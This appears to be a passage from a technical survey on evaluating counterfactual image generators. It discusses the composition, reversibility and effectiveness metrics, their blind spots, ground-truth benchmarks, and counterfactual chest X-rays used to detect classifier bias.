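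- *Composition:* if $W_x(u) = w$, then $Y_{xw}(u) = Y_x(u)$. Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
- *Effectiveness:* $X_{xw}(u) = x$. A variable that someone sets to $x$ has the value $x$.
- *Reversibility:* if $Y_{xw}(u) = y$ and $W_{xy}(u) = w$, then $Y_x(u) = y$. This rules out multiple solutions when variables affect each other in a loop.

In a model without loops, reversibility follows from composition. Joseph Halpern proved that the list is complete, so it needs no further rules of this kind.

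Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, turned the three properties into scores for images. They treat any generator as a function $\hat{f}(x, a, a^*)$ that takes an image, its attributes and the new attributes, and returns a counterfactual image. How it works inside does not matter. The scores are

$$\text{composition} = d\big(x,\ \hat{f}(x, a, a)\big),$$

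$$\text{reversibility} = d\big(x,\ \hat{f}(\hat{f}(x, a, a^*), a^*, a)\big),$$

$$\text{effectiveness}_k = d_k\big(\hat{c}_k(\hat{f}(x, a, a^*)),\ a^*_k\big).$$

Here $d$ is a distance between images, $\hat{c}_k$ is a classifier that predicts attribute $k$ from an image, and $d_k$ compares the prediction with the requested value. The composition score uses a *null intervention*, which sets every attribute to the value it already has and should return the same image. The reversibility score uses a change followed by a second change that undoes it. Repeating either operation several times shows whether small errors build up.

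### A generator that copies its input

Monteiro and colleagues tested the scores on handwritten digits they had coloured. They included two useless generators for comparison. One returns its input unchanged, and the other produces a new digit with the requested attributes without using the original.

| Generator | Distance after a null intervention | Correct digit after changing it | Hue error after changing it | Distance after undoing a change of digit |
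|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input | 0.00 | 10.5% | 32.98 | 0.00 |
| Ignores its input | 19.04 | 97.1% | 1.32 | 19.04 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 1.26 | 7.67 |
| Adversarial network | 4.92 | 94.3% | 1.55 | 9.22 |

The copying generator scores perfectly on composition and reversibility and fails only on effectiveness. The generator that ignores its input does well on effectiveness and badly on the other two. A good score on one measure therefore means little without the others. Repeating the null intervention also reveals a weakness in the ordinary autoencoder. After ten null interventions, its images were 17.36 from the originals, almost as far as those of the generator that ignores its input.

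Improving one score can worsen another. Monteiro and colleagues also changed smiles in celebrity portraits, using a hierarchical autoencoder with 42 layers of codes. When they kept all the codes from the original image, the distance after a null intervention was 3.7 and the F1 score for the requested smile was 84.8 out of 100. When they kept only 8, the F1 score improved to 93.3, but the distance worsened to 20.9.

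### What each score misses

The reversibility score assumes that the counterfactual image contains enough information to recover the original. Suppose an editor puts a hat on a man with curly hair and then takes it off. The picture with the hat does not show the curls, so a correct model given only that picture should return a range of hairstyles, and it would lose points for doing so. A generator that left faint traces of the curls in the hat could score better. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) leaves out reversibility because some changes cannot be undone.

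Composition, which is tested with a null intervention, has no clear meaning for some guided diffusion models. Xia and colleagues use separate guidance weights that depend on which attributes an intervention affects, and a null intervention affects none. Applying guidance anyway would require an arbitrary choice of which attributes count as affected, and without guidance their method is the same sampler as the ordinary one. They therefore report only effectiveness and reversibility.

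Effectiveness depends on a classifier, which may rely on a shortcut. In one of Monteiro and colleagues' datasets, each digit usually had its own colour, such as green for most 3s and violet for most 7s. A classifier trained on these images could learn to identify digits by colour instead of shape. If an editor then changed only the colour of a 7 to green, the classifier would label it a 3, and the edit would be counted as successful.

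Classifiers trained on data where colour was linked to digit identified digits with 90.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.2 per cent for classifiers trained on data where the two were unrelated. Resampling the training images to weaken the link raised accuracy to 96.7 per cent. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring, but resampling was possible only because about 1 per cent of the digits had a random colour.

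A higher classifier score is not always better, either. When a single strong guidance weight amplified age along with the smile, Xia and colleagues' classifier distinguished young faces from old ones more easily than it did in real portraits, where its AUC was 82.8 per cent.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues propose a stricter version of composition that compares different ways of making the same edits. Making someone older and then adding glasses should give the same picture as making both changes at once. This test would detect generators whose output depends on the order of the edits, which the null intervention can miss.

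But as the ellipse experiment showed, a generator can do well on these tests and still produce the wrong counterfactuals, because wrong causal models also satisfy the three rules.

### Identical scores for different pictures

In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues prove a further limit on effectiveness. Suppose a causal model computes the new attributes and a separate renderer draws the picture. Let $\ell(x)$ be the attributes visible in image $x$. A renderer $T$ is *faithful* if its images always have the requested attributes, so that $\ell(T(x, a^*)) = a^*$. Any two faithful renderers then get the same score on every measure that depends only on attributes.

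The proof takes a few lines. Take any photograph $x$ with attributes $a = \ell(x)$. The causal model computes $a^*$ before either renderer runs, so both receive the same request. Because both are faithful,

$$\ell(T_1(x, a^*)) = a^* = \ell(T_2(x, a^*)).$$

Each photograph therefore contributes the same pair, $(a, a^*)$, to both evaluations, and any score calculated from those pairs must be the same.

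One renderer might age the woman in the studio portrait to 65, while the other replaces her with a 65-year-old stranger who has the same listed attributes. Both would have the same effectiveness. When two real renderers differ in effectiveness, the difference reflects only how much of the requested change each failed to make.

Measuring the distance from the original photograph helps to detect when a renderer has produced a different person, but a renderer that changes nothing gets a perfect score. Vishnubhatla and colleagues therefore count a small distance as a success only if the edit took effect. To judge this, they compare each F1 score with the scores from copying the photograph and from generating a face from the attributes alone. For the network they trained from scratch, copying scored 34.9 out of 100 for sex and 0.7 for baldness, while generating from the attributes alone scored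 99.2 and 70.0. A score of 35 would therefore be no better than copying the photograph for sex, but about half the achievable score for baldness.

This network tended to return much the same face for everyone. Neither measure detected this, because the faces had the requested attributes and their distances from the originals looked normal. Comparing the edited pictures with one another would have revealed the problem.

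### Comparing the generators

Melistas and colleagues published the first broad comparison of generators built into causal models. They tested a variational autoencoder, a hierarchical variational autoencoder and an adversarial network on handwritten digits, celebrity portraits from CelebA and brain scans from ADNI. They measured composition, effectiveness, realism (using FID) and *minimality*, which is meant to show whether an edit changed more than it needed to.

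| Test | Autoencoder | Hierarchical autoencoder | Adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: correct digit after changing it | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
| Faces: F1 score for age after changing it | 35.0 | 65.4 | 41.3 |
| Faces: F1 score for baldness after changing it | 41.2 | 61.1 | 49.2 |
| Brains: error in ventricle volume after changing it | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Brains: LPIPS distance after one null intervention | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
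| Brains: LPIPS distance after ten | 0.384 | 0.156 | 0.323 |

The hierarchical autoencoder scored best on most of the tests. The adversarial network produced the most realistic faces when the causal graph had four attributes, but it did not preserve people's identities or backgrounds. The minimality measure was of little use for choosing between the models, which scored 0.352, 0.347 and 0.353 on the brain scans.

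These results are now mainly of historical interest because the hierarchical autoencoder failed on portraits of 256 by 256 pixels and the main comparison included no diffusion models. In 2026, Vishnubhatla and colleagues tested the same three kinds of model on CelebA alongside the Stable Diffusion methods described earlier. In the table, the last two columns describe the images with a changed age, and lower values are better.

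| Method | F1 score, age | F1 score, baldness | FID | LPIPS distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 39.0 | 0.4 | 60.0 | 0.283 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 24.6 | 12.2 | 2.2 | 0.026 |
| Adversarial network | 47.1 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 0.256 |
| Causal-Adapter | 53.0 | 49.7 | 8.2 | 0.166 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, inversion | 85.6 | 40.5 | 33.1 | 0.369 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, inversion-free | 86.6 | 3.9 | 10.8 | 0.078 |

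The newer methods are much better at changing age, but none is best on every measure. The hierarchical autoencoder has by far the best FID because it mostly altered the contrast and left the faces as they were. A generator can score well on realism, as it can on composition, by copying its input.

The hierarchical autoencoder's F1 score for age was 65.4 in the first comparison and 24.6 in the second. The models and classifiers may have been trained differently, so the two scores are not directly comparable. A gap this large is a reason not to rank methods by scores from different papers.

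Researchers still judge counterfactual images by composition, reversibility and effectiveness. Xing and colleagues used all three scores to judge their chest X-ray generators and added a measure of realism.

### Where the correct picture is known

In a few artificial settings, researchers can produce the correct counterfactual and compare a generated image with it directly. For example, in Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a program changes the thickness and brightness of the strokes. The same program can produce the correct counterfactual by applying a different thickness to the same digit.

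Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, used this to compare several generators. The next table gives the errors after a change of thickness. Brightness errors are multiplied by 10, and image errors (mean squared differences between pixels) are multiplied by 100.

| Generator | Thickness error | Brightness error | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|
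| Diffusion method of Sanchez and Tsaftaris | 0.70 | 3.48 | 7.72 |
| De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' hierarchical autoencoder | 0.31 | 0.44 | 2.20 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, simplified | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, full | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The second and third rows are an empirical example of the proposition. The hierarchical autoencoder had slightly smaller errors in both attributes than the simplified method, so an evaluation based on attributes would rank it higher. But its images were more than three times as far from the correct ones as the simplified method's images were.

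The answer here is correct by the program's rules, but thickening the strokes of a finished digit may not produce the digit the same person would have written with a thicker pen.

Computer graphics can also provide correct counterfactuals for comparison. The 3D Shapes dataset has 480,000 images, one for every combination of six factors, such as the colour of the floor and the shape of an object. The correct counterfactual of any image is therefore another image in the set. But the six factors determine the whole picture, so a generator given the new factor values can produce the correct image without using the original. Such a dataset cannot test abduction, because there is no exogenous noise to infer.

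A driving simulator can hold more of the scene fixed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses the city traffic simulator CARLA to build 186 test cases. Each case contains the car carrying the camera and one other road user, such as a car waiting in a side street. The simulator runs the same world once with the car's original movement and once with a different one. The second recording is the correct counterfactual video. A third run, in which the event never happens, serves as a reference.

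Both vehicles follow fixed scripts, so the other driver does not respond when the camera's car brakes or speeds up. A real driver probably would, but the benchmark would count a video showing that response as wrong. The simulator's answers are correct for its own causal model, but that model omits some of the causal effects that matter in real traffic.

### Controlled experiments with a real camera

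With a physical test rig, researchers don't have to simulate the light and the camera. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and the light tunnel later used to test methods for finding causal factors. The light tunnel has 41 numerical variables, and the computer can set 32 of them, including the camera's exposure time and the settings of the lamp and two polarising filters. It can take tens of thousands of images a day. The paper also gives a causal graph for each device, which the researchers checked with randomised experiments.

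To create a test case, someone could photograph the lamp with the filters aligned, turn one filter by 60 degrees and take another photograph. By a standard law of optics, about a quarter as much light should get through after the turn. They could then give a generator the first photograph and the new angle, and compare its output with the second photograph.

The second photograph is not quite a counterfactual, because the lamp flickers and the camera adds new noise to every exposure. Researchers can measure this variation by taking two photographs without changing anything in between. If a generator's error is no larger than the difference between those two, the rig cannot measure any further improvement in accuracy.

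Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann report case studies on other problems, such as recovering causal graphs. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses images from the tunnel to study how accurate predictions remain when conditions change. The tunnel would also suit tests of counterfactual images, though a method that works on images of a lamp and two filters might not work on images of chests or faces.

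### Why a later scan is not a counterfactual

Hospitals often scan the same patient more than once, so a later scan may look like a natural source of correct answers. Suppose a patient has a brain scan at 70 and another at 75, by which time the ventricles have grown. In symbols, the two scans are

$$x_1 = f(v_1, a_1, u_1), \qquad x_2 = f(v_2, a_2, u_2),$$

where $v$ is the ventricle volume, $a$ stands for the other attributes and $u$ is the exogenous noise of the image. The counterfactual scan with larger ventricles is $f(v_2, a_1, u_1)$. It shares the new volume with the later scan, but everything else with the earlier one.

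A scan taken five years later differs from the counterfactual image in its noise, because the patient lies in a slightly different position and perhaps in another scanner. It also differs in other attributes, because nobody intervened on the ventricles. In the causal graph that Vishnubhatla and colleagues use, ventricles grow partly because the brain shrinks. Intervening on ventricle volume therefore leaves brain volume unchanged, whereas the later scan shows changes in both, along with five more years of ageing. If a generator correctly kept brain volume at its old value, its image would look wrong next to that scan.

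A scan taken five years later is the right way to test a prediction of how this patient's brain will look by then, but that is a different question from the counterfactual one. A second scan taken a few minutes after the first shows how much scans vary for reasons unrelated to the patient's health, since hardly anything about the patient has changed.

### Testing classifiers with counterfactual images

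Errors in counterfactual images matter most when people use the images to make decisions about something else. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test classifiers that detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays. A good classifier should not rely on the patient's age or sex as a shortcut. To test this, a generator produces 16 versions of each X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and the researchers measure how the classifier's predictions vary.

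One of their measures is the average error over all 16 versions. Another is the *flip rate*, the share of versions for which the classifier's yes-or-no answer differs from its answer on the original:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{16N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{16} \big[\,\text{answer on } x_i \ne \text{answer on version } m \text{ of } x_i\,\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of patients and each bracket equals 1 if its content is true. The flip rate requires no diagnosis, so it can be calculated for X-rays that no radiologist has labelled.

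To test the measures, Ibrahim and colleagues gave classifiers known biases. In the simplest case, they raised the predicted odds of disease for every woman. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a woman's predicted probability from 0.40 to 0.64, which can change the answer from no to yes. Comparing how well the classifier ranks patients within each sex would not reveal this bias, because the order of the women stays the same. In other cases, they linked effusion to being female by removing most of the men with effusions and most of the healthy women from the training data, or linked it to old age in a similar way.

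| Classifier | Error on the original X-rays | Average error over the counterfactual versions |
|---|---|---|
| No added bias | 0.444 | 0.594 |
| Offset of 0.5 for women | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| Offset of 1 for women | 0.443 | 0.771 |
| Offset of 2 for women | 0.502 | 0.919 |
| Strongest sex bias in training | 0.443 | 0.699 |
| Strongest age bias in training | 0.512 | 0.758 |

Testing on the original X-rays missed several of the biases. The classifier with the strongest sex bias had almost the same error on these X-rays as the one with no added bias, but a clearly larger error on the counterfactual versions. Ibrahim and colleagues made nine comparisons between a classifier and a more biased one. Averaged over three repetitions, the more biased classifier had a higher error on the counterfactual images in 8.66 of the nine comparisons, and on the original images in 6.33.

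The absolute flip rates are harder to interpret. A classifier trained on one hospital collection and tested on another had a flip rate of 14.3 per cent with no added bias. The strongest sex bias raised the rate only to 15.8 per cent, and the strongest age bias to 17.4 per cent. Most of the flips therefore had a source other than the added bias. The classifier may already have relied on age and sex, or the generator may have changed the X-rays in ways it should not have.

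Suppose the generator accidentally adds or removes an effusion in 14 per cent of the images when it changes a patient's sex. A perfect classifier would then have a flip rate of 14 per cent, and a hospital might reject it for the generator's mistakes. The opposite error, accepting a classifier that relies on sex, is more dangerous. A generator that copied its input would give every image classifier a flip rate of zero, including one that relied heavily on sex.

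Testing more patients does not remove such errors. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that counterfactual images can give more precise averages for small groups, because every patient's image can be converted into one from the group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients belong to a group, and the classifier's predictions for that group have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average over the 100 real patients has a standard error of 0.03, while the average over counterfactual versions of all 10,000 could have one of about 0.003. But the proof assumes that the causal model is correct. If the generator shifts predictions by 0.05, the average will also be off by about 0.05, despite its smaller standard error.

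Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the generator's realism and causal validity. They recommend checking the generator separately and continuing to test classifiers on real data from elsewhere. One simple check is a null intervention, in which the generator redraws an X-ray without changing the patient's age or sex. If the classifier's output then changes, age and sex cannot be the reason. This check would miss errors the generator makes only when it changes the patient's sex, so a radiologist would also have to look for effusions that appear or disappear in the edited images.
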